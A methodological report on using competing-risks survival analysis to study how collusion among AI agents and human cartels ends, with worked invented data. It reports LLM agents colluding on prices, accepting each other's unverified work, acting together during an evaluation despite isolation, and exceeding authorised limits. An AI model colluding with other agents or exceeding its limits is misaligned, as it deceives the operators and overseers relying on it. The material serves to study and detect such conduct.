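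Recording two causes for each ending is better than forcing a choice between them. The immediate cause is the last event before joint conduct stopped, and the underlying cause is the earlier change that made that event likely. In the pipe case, the immediate cause was enforcement and the underlying cause was competition from outside the cartel. If an operator installs a new model and the updated AI agent undercuts its partner two rounds later, the immediate cause is defection and the underlying cause is technical. If an analysis allows only one cause per spell, the analyst should decide in advance which to use, then repeat the estimates with the other.

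Two people should code every ending separately, without seeing each other's answers, and the study should report how often they agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose they agree on 40 of 50 endings, or 80 per cent, and each of them has used enforcement for half of the endings, defection for 30 per cent and entry for 20 per cent. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

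(0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.68.

It also matters which causes the coders disagree about. If most of the ten disputed cases turn on whether defection or entry ended the arrangement, the total number of endings is still sound, but any comparison of those two causes is weak. Two copies of the same LLM would be a poor substitute for two coders, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### What to log

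Coders can apply these rules only if someone has kept the necessary records:

- Messages between agents, with times, since they may contain an explicit agreement or a decision to abandon it.
- Actions, such as prices or verdicts, and the profit or reward that followed.
- The model version and instructions behind each agent, with the date of every change.
- The contents of each agent's memory in each round.
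- Membership: which agents were present, and when each joined or left the joint conduct.
- Outside interventions, with the reason for each.

The record needs the most detail about the agents' memory. When Cahyono deleted past messages from both GPT-6-Luna agents as the reward stopped, their collusion ended. When he deleted their private reflections instead, they still colluded in 66 per cent of episodes. DeepSeek pairs went on colluding almost all the time whichever part he deleted. An entry such as "memory partly cleared" would therefore be too vague to explain an ending. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their latest episodes, collusion lasted only as long as they could still remember rewarded ones. That kind of ending comes some time after the reward stops, without the operator doing anything that day.

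In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another acted together during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to reconstruct when the joint activity began and which agents took part. Some activity was missing from the data, and they had no explanation for why many of the agents stopped at the same point. Two of the three work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such cases to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether different instances colluded.

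### Arrangements that re-form

Courts face a similar problem when a firm leaves a cartel and comes back. In the marine hose case, the European Commission treated Trelleborg's interrupted participation as one continuous infringement. Lexgo's *Commission decision on marine hoses cartel partially annulled by the General Court* reports that the EU's General Court disagreed. Others had tried to restart the cartel during the break, but there was no indication that Trelleborg had illegal contacts in that time or even knew of those efforts. The court accepted that its participation could still count as a single repeated infringement. A log can also distinguish repeated from continuous collusion by giving the arrangement one number and each active period its own number, with separate dates for every member.

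The law also allows the acceptable gap to depend on how long the whole plan runs. In a plan that runs for many years, a break of several months may not matter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Single continuous infringement*. That may be fair in court, but a fixed tolerance is better for a survival estimate. If the tolerance grew with age, old arrangements would survive lapses that ended young ones, and collusion would seem to become more stable over time even if nothing about it had changed.

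Later spells may differ from first ones. After Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding Gemini pair with a fresh agent and kept paying the reward, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. No pair colluded in the first episode after the swap, so with no tolerance for lapses, every swap ended a spell. A five-episode tolerance would count those 13 runs as unbroken spells and hide the change of member. It seems safer to count collusion before and after a lapse as one spell only when the members are the same. The analysis also has to allow for repeated spells from one pair, because twenty spells from one pair provide much less information than one spell from each of twenty pairs.

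### Members that change identity

It can be hard to decide whether the members are the same. Idowu and colleagues treat how much a developer can modify an agent before it becomes a new one as an open question. A duration study can avoid settling this by separately recording the agent's position in the market, model, instructions and memory, and stating which of these must continue for the member to count as the same.

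An agent's name is not enough to show that the same agent is still taking part. In Cahyono's experiment, the fresh agent took over its predecessor's name, and neither agent was told of the change. In the runs without a reward, a coder who had only the names and verdicts would see a long-standing partner suddenly refuse to accept unverified work, and would record a defection. But the newcomer had never joined the collusion, so it could not defect. The right code would be a technical ending, or enforcement if the operator had made the swap to stop the collusion.

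In Cahyono's result, a fresh agent running the same model did not carry on the arrangement. This suggests that memory should count for more than the name or the model, at least for LLM agents. A routine upgrade is harder to classify because the new model may inherit the old one's notes. The simplest course is to record the upgrade as an event and treat the spell as continuing if the joint conduct continues.

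If an agent is a copy, the record should identify the agent it was copied from. When an operator copies a colluding agent, with its memory, into a second market and the copy starts colluding there, the two arrangements share a history and are not independent observations. If the copy joins the original market instead, it counts as an entrant until it takes part in the joint conduct, which may happen in its first round.

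## Estimating survival when several causes compete

Once every spell has a length and a coded ending, a researcher can estimate how long arrangements last, how fast each cause ends those still running, and what share of all arrangements each cause ends. These need separate estimates because the causes compete. An arrangement that an operator has shut down can no longer end by defection. Most of the methods come from medicine, where a patient who dies of cancer cannot later die of heart disease.

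One invented data set illustrates all of them. A platform follows each of 100 pairs of pricing agents for three months from the time the pair starts colluding.

| Month | Running at the start | Enforcement | Defection | Entry | Running at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| 3 | 42 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The 24 pairs still colluding at the end of month 3 are censored. To keep things simple, there are no technical endings.

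### How long arrangements last

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival curve multiplies together the shares of spells that got through each month:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where n is the number running at the start of a month and d the number that ended in it from any cause. Survival is 0.70 after one month, 0.70 × 42/70 = 0.42 after two and 0.42 × 24/42 = 0.24 after three.

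A simple count of survivors would give the same answers here. The formula is needed when the platform stops observing some spells before they end. Suppose it could no longer observe 20 of the 70 pairs after month 1, and 20 of the other 50 stopped colluding in month 2. Only 30 pairs would be known to have lasted two months, but the estimate would still be 0.70 × 30/50 = 0.42. This assumes that the 20 unobserved pairs stopped colluding at the same rate as the 50 observed ones.

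*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses these curves for LLM agents and calculates the uncertainty with Greenwood's formula. The standard error is S(t) times the square root of the sum of d/[n(n − d)] over the months up to t. For the 100 spells, the standard error at three months is 0.043, so the 95 per cent interval for survival is 0.16 to 0.32.

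The average length of a spell is unknown because 24 spells have no observed end. The platform can, however, calculate the average time spent colluding within the first three months. If spells end only at the end of a month, this is 1 + 0.70 + 0.42 = 2.12 months.

### How fast each cause strikes, and how much it ends

The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which spells still running end from one given cause. In monthly data it is the number of endings from cause k divided by the number of spells running at the start of the month:

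hₖ(t) = dₖ(t)/n(t).

| Month | Enforcement | Defection | Entry | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Defections drop from 15 to 3 over the three months, but the hazard of defection only halves. Enforcement ends about as many spells in month 3 as in month 1, although its hazard almost triples.

Cumulative incidence is the share of all spells that have ended from one given cause by a given time, with the other causes at work. The Aalen-Johansen estimate of it weights each month's hazard by the share of spells still running when the month began:

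Fₖ(t) = S(0)hₖ(1) + S(1)hₖ(2) + … + S(t − 1)hₖ(t), with S(0) = 1.

The estimated probability that collusion ends through defection is 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.071 = 0.25. The probability is 0.36 for enforcement and 0.15 for entry, which leaves a 0.24 probability that collusion is still running. The 95 per cent interval is 0.17 to 0.33 for defection and 0.08 to 0.22 for entry, so even the ranking of these two causes is uncertain.

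Because the formula includes survival, the cumulative incidence of one cause depends on the hazards of all causes, and therefore on how fast spells end overall. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives an example with AI agents that can either complete a task or exceed their authorised limits. If each outcome has a hazard of 0.01 per attempt, 9.2 per cent of agents exceed their limits within ten attempts. If each has a hazard of 0.10, 44.6 per cent do, although the two hazards are still equal.

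### The common error

Kaplan-Meier curves overstate the total share of spells that have ended if we draw one for each cause, count all other endings as censored and add up one minus the height of each curve. For the 100 spells, this method gives 0.49 for enforcement, 0.29 for defection and 0.21 for entry. The total is 0.98, but only 0.76 of the spells have ended.

The surplus arises because the shortcut keeps counting spells that have already ended from other causes, as the enforcement figure shows. Enforcement ends 10 spells in month 1, so the shortcut treats 90 as still running. Applying month 2's hazard of 0.20 to all 90 gives 18 enforcement endings. But 20 of those 90 had already ended by defection or entry, so the platform could act against only the remaining 70, and it ended 14. In month 3 the shortcut gives about 21 enforcement endings, compared with 12 in the data.

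*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have read such figures as probabilities in an ideal world where the other causes do not exist. On that reading, 49 per cent of spells would have ended by enforcement within three months if nobody had defected and no entrant had arrived. That could be a useful thing to know, but it is correct only if the risks are independent. Pairs on the verge of defecting may, for example, be the ones that an operator would soon have noticed. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis*, point out that data on first endings alone cannot settle this without an assumption that nobody can test. (A later section covers the bounds that remain when the risks may be dependent.)

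### Regression on the rate: the cause-specific Cox model

The estimates so far describe all 100 spells together. To find out whether arrangements end faster in some conditions than in others, a researcher needs a regression. David Cox's model, applied to one cause at a time, is

hₖ(t | x) = hₖ₀(t) × exp(βₖx).

Here x is a covariate, a measured feature of the spell, and hₖ₀(t) is the hazard when x is 0, which can take any shape over time. When x rises by 1, the hazard is multiplied by exp(βₖ), the hazard ratio. The model measures how covariates raise or lower the rate at which a given cause ends spells that are still running. Levenstein and Suslow fitted this kind of model to their cartels.

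To estimate βₖ, the analyst treats endings from other causes as censored. This is correct here, although it was the mistake in the shortcut above, because a hazard at a given time concerns only the spells still running then. The error comes from converting one cause's hazard into a probability without accounting for the hazards of the other causes.

Suppose the platform audits some markets more often, and this doubles the enforcement hazard there in every month but leaves the hazards of defection and entry unchanged. With x = 1 for these markets, the hazard ratio is 2 for enforcement and 1 for defection. The shares after three months change as follows.

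| After three months | Usual audits | Enforcement hazard doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Still running | 0.240 | 0.069 |
| Ended by enforcement | 0.360 | 0.577 |
| Ended by defection | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Ended by entry | 0.150 | 0.127 |

Doubling the enforcement hazard less than doubles the share of spells that enforcement ends, because fewer spells remain for the platform to act against in later months. Defection's share falls from 0.25 to about 0.23, although each running pair is still as likely to defect in any given month. In month 2, for example, 60 pairs are left instead of 70, so a defection hazard of 0.10 produces six defections instead of seven.

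*Different competing risks models applied to data from the Australian Orthopaedic Association* warns, in the case of joint replacements, that a cause's hazard and its incidence can move in opposite directions. If heavier auditing also made members 10 per cent more likely to defect in each month, the share of collusion ended by defection would be 0.247, still slightly below the original 0.25.

### Regression on the share: the Fine-Gray model

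Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed a model in 1999 that links a covariate directly to cumulative incidence:

1 − Fₖ(t | x) = [1 − Fₖ₀(t)] raised to the power exp(γₖx).

A positive γₖ means that a feature goes with a larger share of spells ending from cause k by a given time, and a negative γₖ means a smaller share. Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues caution that the size of γₖ does not measure the change in that share.

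The Fine-Gray model uses the subdistribution hazard, whose denominator permanently includes spells that ended from another cause. The cause-specific hazard divides only by the spells still running. In month 2 of the original data, 7 of the 70 pairs still running defected, so the cause-specific hazard was 0.10. The subdistribution hazard was 7/85, or 0.082, because its denominator also included the 15 pairs that had ended by enforcement or entry.

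The Fine-Gray denominator includes spells that other causes have already ended, which many people find odd. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, help explain this with the reduction factor, the share of that denominator still running. Multiplying the cause-specific hazard by this factor gives the subdistribution hazard. The factor starts at 1 and falls as other causes end more spells. In month 2 it is 70/85, or 0.82.

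Doubling enforcement makes the reduction factor fall faster, which changes the Fine-Gray coefficient for defection. Defection's subdistribution hazard is unchanged in month 1, 14 per cent lower in month 2 and 44 per cent lower in month 3. Over the three months, defection's share falls from 0.25 to 0.227, which gives a subdistribution hazard ratio of log(1 − 0.227)/log(1 − 0.25), or about 0.90.

Audits did not change how members behaved towards their partners in this data set. The ratio of 0.90 for defection is below 1 only because enforcement caught some pairs before either member defected. A reader who sees that ratio next to the word "audits" will probably conclude, wrongly, that auditing makes members more loyal to each other.

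*Rare Event Approximation Between Subdistribution Hazard Ratio and Cause-specific Hazard Ratio* offers a quick way to spot this. When the ending of interest is uncommon, the Fine-Gray ratio is roughly the cause-specific ratio multiplied by the ratio of overall survival in the two groups. At the start of month 3, 24 pairs were running under heavy auditing and 42 under usual auditing, so a cause-specific ratio of 1 gives a Fine-Gray ratio of about 24/42, or 0.57. The exact ratio for that month is 0.56.

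Statisticians disagree about how much to use the Fine-Gray model. In a post for the training firm Statistical Horizons, Paul Allison argues that it is not valid for causal inference and can give completely misleading results, and he recommends cause-specific hazards instead. Austin, Allignol and Fine (2017), in *The number of primary events per variable affects estimation*, note a growing acceptance that it is the right model for studying incidence. These positions can be reconciled because they concern different questions. An operator forecasting how many of its markets will see a defection this quarter needs the share of markets affected, which Fine-Gray provides directly. The cause-specific hazard is a better starting point for studying what makes arrangements end, which is the subject of this report. A study that publishes a Fine-Gray coefficient for one cause should also publish the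 cause-specific hazard ratios for all causes.

### A version for agents that act in rounds

Cox's model treats time as continuous, so two spells should almost never end at the same moment. Simulated agents act in numbered rounds, and many spells can end in the same one. A multinomial logit model suits such data better. In each round a running spell either continues or ends from one of the causes, and the probability of ending from cause k is

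hₖ(t | x) = exp(aₖ(t) + bₖx) / [1 + Σₘ exp(aₘ(t) + bₘx)],

where the sum runs over all the causes. The 1 in the denominator stands for continuing, so the probabilities of continuing and of each ending always add up to 1. The terms aₖ(t) let the hazard vary with age. With three periods each can have its own value, but with 300 rounds it is better to use a smooth curve.

To fit the model, the analyst makes one row for each spell in each period that it was running. The invented data give 100 + 70 + 42 = 212 rows, each labelled "continues", "enforcement", "defection" or "entry". Ordinary multinomial regression software can then estimate the hazards, and the Aalen-Johansen formula converts them into the cumulative incidence for any value of x.

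Another option is to fit a separate yes-or-no regression for each cause, which *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) describes as a way to use standard classification algorithms. But the hazards can then add up to more than 1. Although the calculation splits into one part per cause in continuous time, *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) points out that it does not in discrete time, because the chance that a spell continues depends on all the causes at once.

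The coefficients of the multinomial model are also easy to misread. The factor exp(bₖ) multiplies the odds of ending from cause k rather than continuing, and those odds can rise just because continuing has become less likely. In month 1 of the original data, 15 pairs defected for every 70 that continued. With enforcement doubled, 15 defected for every 60 that continued, so the odds of defection were 1.17 times as high. In months 2 and 3, they were 1.5 and 2.0 times as high.

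| Model | Ratio for defection when the enforcement hazard doubles | What the ratio describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific Cox | 1.0 | How fast running pairs defect |
| Fine-Gray | About 0.9 | The share of all pairs that end by defection |
| Multinomial, monthly periods | 1.17, 1.5 and 2.0 in months 1, 2 and 3 | The odds of defecting as opposed to continuing |

So the same pairs can seem to defect more, less or equally often under heavy auditing. The multinomial distortion nearly disappears when periods are short. If month 1 consisted of 30 daily rounds with the same overall survival, doubling enforcement would multiply the daily odds of defecting by only 1.004. Simulations usually record every round, and researchers with such data should not combine the rounds into longer periods. If the periods have to be long, comparing the fitted hazards is safer than comparing the coefficients.

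### Spells that come into view late

A platform may discover collusion only some time after it began. Such a spell joins the group at risk at the age when it enters the data, as does a spell that must reach a minimum length before it counts. Suppose the platform finds 30 more pairs that have already colluded for one month, and 12 of them stop during the following month. They should join the 70 already at risk in month 2. Then 40 of 100 spells end that month, and the hazard stays at 0.40. Counting the new pairs from month 1 would wrongly lower that month's hazard from 30/100 to 30/130, or 0.23.

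*Time-Specific Multinomial Logistic Regression for Competing Risks* (2026) deals with late entry by estimating the probability of each ending given that the spell was still running when observation began. For a pair that has already lasted one month, the chance of ending by defection before the end of month 3 is (0.07 + 0.03)/0.70, or 0.14. The earlier figure of 0.25 applies only to new pairs. The calculation follows directly from the cause-specific hazards. Putter and colleagues explain that it is awkward with a Fine-Gray model because the denominator includes spells that ended before the pair reached that age.

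Late entry also has to be uninformative. If the platform starts watching a pair because a customer complained about it, that pair is probably closer to enforcement than others of its age, and pooling it with them will overstate the hazard of enforcement.

### Covariates that change during a spell

Operators update models, rewrite instructions and change audit schedules while arrangements are running, so many covariates will change partway through. The row-per-period layout handles this easily, since each row can hold the values for its period.

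Labelling a spell by something that happened to it later is a mistake. Suppose an operator upgrades half of the 42 pairs still running at the start of month 3, and the upgrade has no effect. Nine of the 21 upgraded pairs end in month 3, and so do nine of the other 21. An analyst who labels spells "ever upgraded" from the beginning finds, over the three months, nine endings in 63 pair-months among the upgraded pairs, a monthly rate of 14 per cent, and 67 endings in 149 pair-months among the rest, or 45 per cent. The upgrade seems to cut the rate by two thirds, but only because a pair had to survive two months to receive it.

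*A review of the use of time‐varying covariates* distinguishes external covariates from internal ones. An audit timetable set in advance is external, because the members' behavior does not affect it. The gap between two members' prices is internal. A widening gap may cause the breakdown or be the first sign that one is already under way, and an analyst cannot tell which from a regression. Adjusting for the gap can also hide the effects of other covariates, such as audits. If audits end collusion by making members' prices diverge, an analyst who adjusts for the gap will underestimate the audits' effect.

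Fine-Gray models also have trouble with covariates that change over time. A pair that the platform shut down in month 1 is still in the denominator in month 3, when it has no price gap to record. *Simulation shows undesirable results for competing risks analysis with time-dependent covariates* describes a method that carries forward the last known value, and adds that cumulative incidence is not clearly defined with such covariates. This is another reason to use cause-specific hazards for logs of AI agents, where almost everything worth measuring changes over time.

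### How many endings are enough

The precision of a regression for one cause depends on how many spells ended from that cause. Austin and colleagues tested this for the Fine-Gray model, using simulated patients with nine characteristics similar to those of real heart attack patients. Endings from the competing cause contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Accurate estimates generally required 40 to 50 endings from the cause of interest per covariate, but ten per covariate were enough if every covariate was either continuous or a reasonably common yes-or-no feature.

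The 100 invented spells could support three covariates for enforcement, two for defection and one for entry under the more lenient rule, but none under the stricter rule. The stricter rule matters when a feature is very rare or nearly universal, such as when only four pairs in a hundred run a certain model.

A planner can work backwards from the effect that the study should be able to detect. A standard formula for the number of endings needed from one cause, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent level, is

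endings = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p(1 − p) × (log HR)²],

where p is the share of spells with the feature and HR the hazard ratio. To detect a doubling when half of the spells have the feature, this comes to 66 endings. About 47 per cent of spells would end by enforcement in the example, averaged over the two audit regimes, so a study of enforcement needs roughly 140 spells. Entry is rarer. If some feature doubled its hazard, entry would end about 21 per cent of spells on average, and the study would need roughly 310.

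These figures assume that the spells are independent. Repeated spells from the same pair, or hundreds of runs of one LLM with one prompt, provide less information than the same number of independent spells. Simulation makes it easy to add runs, but more runs do not by themselves add variety.

### Checking the model

Both Cox's model and the Fine-Gray model assume proportional hazards, meaning that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. An audit programme that has no effect for a month and then doubles enforcement breaks this assumption. The fitted ratio would fall between 1 and 2, depending on how long the study ran.

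*Impact of morbidity on care need increase and mortality in nursing homes* uses two common checks of whether a hazard ratio stays constant. The first plots the Schoenfeld residuals, which compare the covariate's value for each spell that ends with its average among the spells at risk at that time. A trend in the residuals over time means that the ratio is changing. The second lets the covariate's effect vary with age in the regression to see whether the fit improves.

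Putter and colleagues show that a covariate will rarely be proportional in both models at once, because the reduction factor changes over time. If both models pass the check, probably either the other causes are rare or there are too few data to reveal a problem. In the simulated trials of *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026), the estimates from the two models moved further apart as the competing event became more common. The estimates are likely to be far apart for collusion data too, because competing events are likely to be common. In the invented data, they account for two thirds of all endings, with defection as the event of interest.

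Two simpler checks need no theory. The analyst can compare the model's predicted cumulative incidence for each group with that group's Aalen-Johansen estimate. After fitting a separate Fine-Gray model for each cause, the analyst should also add up the predicted shares, because the total can exceed 1, as Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues note.

### What researchers have estimated for AI agents

The largest application of these methods to LLM agents is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a study of patience presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1, which ended the episode, or keep waiting. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received 2. Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 episodes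 with eight LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the agent's assigned character, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

The study used Kaplan-Meier curves and a discrete-time hazard model, the two-outcome version of the multinomial model. Of all agents, 17.6 per cent claimed early, and 6.2 per cent did so at the first opportunity. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to play a child as for one told to play an adult. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by a factor of 1.10, and seeing other agents' choices made practically no difference. The hazard stayed low throughout for GPT-4o-mini, peaked early for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama-3.1-8B.

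An average over all these agents would hide such differences. The overall hazard starts high and then drops, but much of the drop seems to come from mixing agents that claim at once with agents that hardly ever claim, rather than from waiting becoming a habit. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the assigned characters, the early peak shrank and the hazard became flatter. Pooling defended and undefended prices has the same effect as mixing these agents.

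The study shows that estimating hazards for LLM agents round by round is practical on a large scale, but it did not measure collusion or competing risks. Each agent chose alone, with no partner to betray, and a run could end before step 20 only through the agent's own claim. With a single cause and a fixed horizon, one minus Kaplan-Meier correctly estimates the probability that a run has ended by a given step, so the common error of using it this way when causes compete cannot arise.

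Bogdanov and colleagues also sorted 13,780 of the agents' stated reasons for claiming into seven categories. Impulse accounted for 42.6 per cent of the reasons given in the first six steps and 16.0 per cent in the last six, when weighing costs and benefits became the most common reason. An Aalen-Johansen estimate that treated these categories as seven competing causes would describe only what agents wrote, and Bogdanov and colleagues decline to treat the labels as the mechanism behind the choice.

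Bouke's statistical approach comes closer. His model treats the ways an agent's task can end as competing events and uses the Aalen-Johansen method to estimate the incidence of each. However, it concerns agents that exceed their limits, not collusion, and he has hardly any data to fit it to. None of the 102 safety evaluations he audited reported everything the full model requires, and 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing.

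One of Bouke's conditions, which applies directly to pricing simulations, is that a run should stop at a horizon fixed in advance, regardless of how it is going. Keppo and colleagues' rule of stopping after 100 stable rounds violates this condition. If stable pairs are also the least likely to break up, the rule ends observation of the most durable arrangements before it is clear how long they would last, and a hazard estimated from the remaining runs would be too high.

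As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a competing-risks model to collusion among AI agents. The closest studies measure other things. Keppo and colleagues timed how long collusion takes to form. It took an average of 195 rounds with two sellers and 542 with four, and with five it did not form within 1,000 rounds. Cahyono measured how often pairs kept accepting unverified work after he removed the reward or replaced a partner. He started the different treatments from copies of the same saved runs, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean. But he chose when to impose each treatment, so his data cannot show which cause would have come first if all of them could have occurred.

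## What the method has shown for human price cartels

Researchers have fitted competing-risks models to human cartels, which courts and competition authorities document in detail. The results show what the method can establish and where it misleads, though they come from firms rather than AI agents, and nearly all of those firms were caught.

### How long the cartels lasted and how they ended

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. Most of them sold goods such as chemicals, steel or paper to other firms. The 81 cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a range of 1 to 29. About 30 per cent lasted less than five years and 23 per cent more than ten.

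The data cover 654 cartel-years, a cartel-year being one year in which one cartel was running and could have ended. All 81 cartels did end, so about 12 per cent of running cartels ended each year. Levenstein and Suslow divide the endings into "antitrust death", in which an authority intervened without a member volunteering, and "natural death", which covers everything else. Natural death includes amnesty applications, in which a member reports the cartel in return for a reduced penalty or none. (Most authorities call this leniency.)

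| How the cartel ended | Group | Cartels | Mean duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation prompted by a whistleblower or other source | Antitrust | 29 | 8.2 |
| Investigation that grew out of another case | Antitrust | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | Antitrust | 7 | 4.0 |
| Amnesty application by a member | Natural | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | Natural | 7 | 6.4 |
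| Cheating | Natural | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | Apparently natural | 2 | 4.5 |

The mean durations in the last column do not measure how fast each cause ends cartels, so they do not show that outside producers destroy cartels faster than cheating does. If authorities ended 8 per cent of running cartels every year and cheating ended 1 per cent, the cartels ended by each would have the same mean duration. The means differ only when the balance between causes changes as cartels age, or when different kinds of cartel end in different ways. Amnesty cartels were probably old partly because the US only began to offer automatic amnesty in 1993, and the EU started its programme in 1996. A cartel formed in 1980 had to survive for over a decade before any member could use either.

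The groups are also small. If durations vary as much within each group as in the whole sample, the mean for the six cheating cartels has a standard error of about 2.4 years. The 2.6-year gap between the amnesty and cheating groups could easily be chance.

### Which features went with survival

Levenstein and Suslow fitted a cause-specific Cox model to each group of endings. The table gives their main hazard ratios, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published z-statistics. Ratios above 1 mean faster endings.

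| Feature | Antitrust death | Natural death |
|---|---|---|
| Year after 1995 | 4.36 (2.0 to 9.4) | 4.17 (1.7 to 10.3) |
| A trade association helped to run the cartel | 2.52 (1.3 to 5.0) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.80) |
| Members assigned markets or customers | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.59 (0.20 to 1.7) |
| Members punished cheating | 0.39 (0.16 to 0.96) | 4.11 (1.2 to 14.2) |
| Members had a compensation scheme | Not in the model | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.61) |
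| A member could not cover its interest payments | Not in the model | 3.41 (1.2 to 9.9) |

A trade association gave cartel members a place to talk and settle disputes, which protected the cartel from collapse, but it also left a written record for investigators. A model that pooled all endings would have mixed these two effects, which is why it helps to separate the causes.

Cartels with a member in financial trouble broke up more than three times as fast as others (last row), which supports the theory that impatient members leave. Neither general interest rates nor the number of members made a detectable difference.

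The intervals are wide because there were only 32 natural deaths. The main model of these deaths has seven features, which leaves fewer than five deaths per feature, about half of what even the lenient rule in the previous section requires. The result for compensation still looks fairly reliable, with a ratio between 0.14 and 0.18 in every version of the model. The ratio for punishment ranges from 2.5 to 4.1 and is not statistically significant in the smallest sample.

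The result for the years after 1995 is probably too high. Every cartel in the sample was still active after 1990, so none could have ended before then. But 654 cartel-years is almost exactly 81 times the mean duration, which suggests the model counts the years before 1990 as time at risk. Including those years lowers the estimated hazard before 1995 and makes the hazard after 1995 look higher by comparison. Counting each older cartel as at risk only from its age in 1990 would avoid this.

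In Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 manuscript, cartels that acted to keep outsiders out had hazard ratios for natural death between 1.8 and 3.0. This means they were more likely to break up, though most of the ratios are not significant. Levenstein and Suslow write, however, that these cartels were somewhat less likely to break up. Cartels may have taken such action mainly when outsiders already threatened them, which would explain the ratios.

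### Punishment and compensation: cause or symptom?

Almost every cartel in the sample relied on the threat of punishment, but only 19 per cent carried it out. In the basic theory, a threat that works never has to be used. So when a cartel punishes a member, often the threat has already failed or the members never really agreed on the terms. In the pre-insulated pipe cartel, the producer Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the market leader, ABB. Prices in major markets then fell by 20 per cent, although the members kept meeting.

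Levenstein and Suslow interpret punishment mainly as a sign of such disagreements. If they are right, a cartel that stopped punishing its members would not last longer as a result.

Compensation is harder to interpret. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance what to do when a member sold more than its share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Such a rule reduces the gain from overselling and spares members a price war when sales differ from the plan by chance, so there is good reason to think that compensation itself keeps cartels together. But members need some trust in each other to set up such a scheme, and cartels with more trust might have lasted longer anyway.

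Levenstein and Suslow could not tell when a cartel began using compensation schemes or punishment, so they marked it as using a practice if it had done so at any point in its life. Long-lived cartels had more years in which to adopt either one. This is the "ever upgraded" error from the previous section, and it makes both practices look more protective than they are. The study may therefore overstate the benefit of compensation. The link between punishment and natural death appears despite the error, so the true link could be stronger.

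Cartels that used punishment were also ended less often by antitrust action. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that price wars look like competition, so customers complain less, but the coding error could also explain some of this result.

### Why a legal ending may have an economic cause

An authority was involved in ending 66 of the 81 cartels, or about 80 per cent, if amnesty applications count. The law was not necessarily the underlying cause in all of them, because a member that wants to leave anyway can apply for amnesty on the way out. Levenstein and Suslow call the authority in such cases "the instrument of the defecting firm".

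The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in both methionine, a feed additive, and methylglucamine, a chemical used in medical imaging. When it came under investigation over vitamins, it gave evidence about the methionine cartel but did not mention the methylglucamine cartel. Monsanto, a large and growing methionine producer, had refused to join that cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. The methylglucamine cartel was still profitable, and its two members controlled the whole world market.

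In the wax cartel, Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency in March 2005, a month after members failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg. Enforcement was the immediate cause of the cartel's end, but the underlying cause was the failed negotiation, not a secret price cut or a new entrant. A member of the laminated tubes cartel applied for amnesty because it wanted to sell in the US, which the cartel agreement did not allow.

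Cartel members may be convicted long after the cartel has ended. The members of the vitamin B6 cartel gave it up in 1994 because of Chinese competition, but Roche, one of the members, did not receive a US subpoena in the vitamins case until 1998. Treating the prosecution as the end of the cartel would therefore give the wrong date and the wrong cause.

How a study classifies leniency can determine its main result. Levenstein and Suslow count the 17 amnesty cases as natural deaths, so antitrust action accounts for 60 per cent of endings and ends about 7.5 per cent of running cartels a year. A 2011 study by Giesen treats immunity applications as part of the authority's investigation. If Levenstein and Suslow's data were classified that way, antitrust action would account for 81 per cent of endings and end 10 per cent of running cartels a year, while the annual rate of natural death would fall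 from 4.9 to 2.3 per cent. Giving leniency its own category is safer, unless the study already records two causes for each ending.

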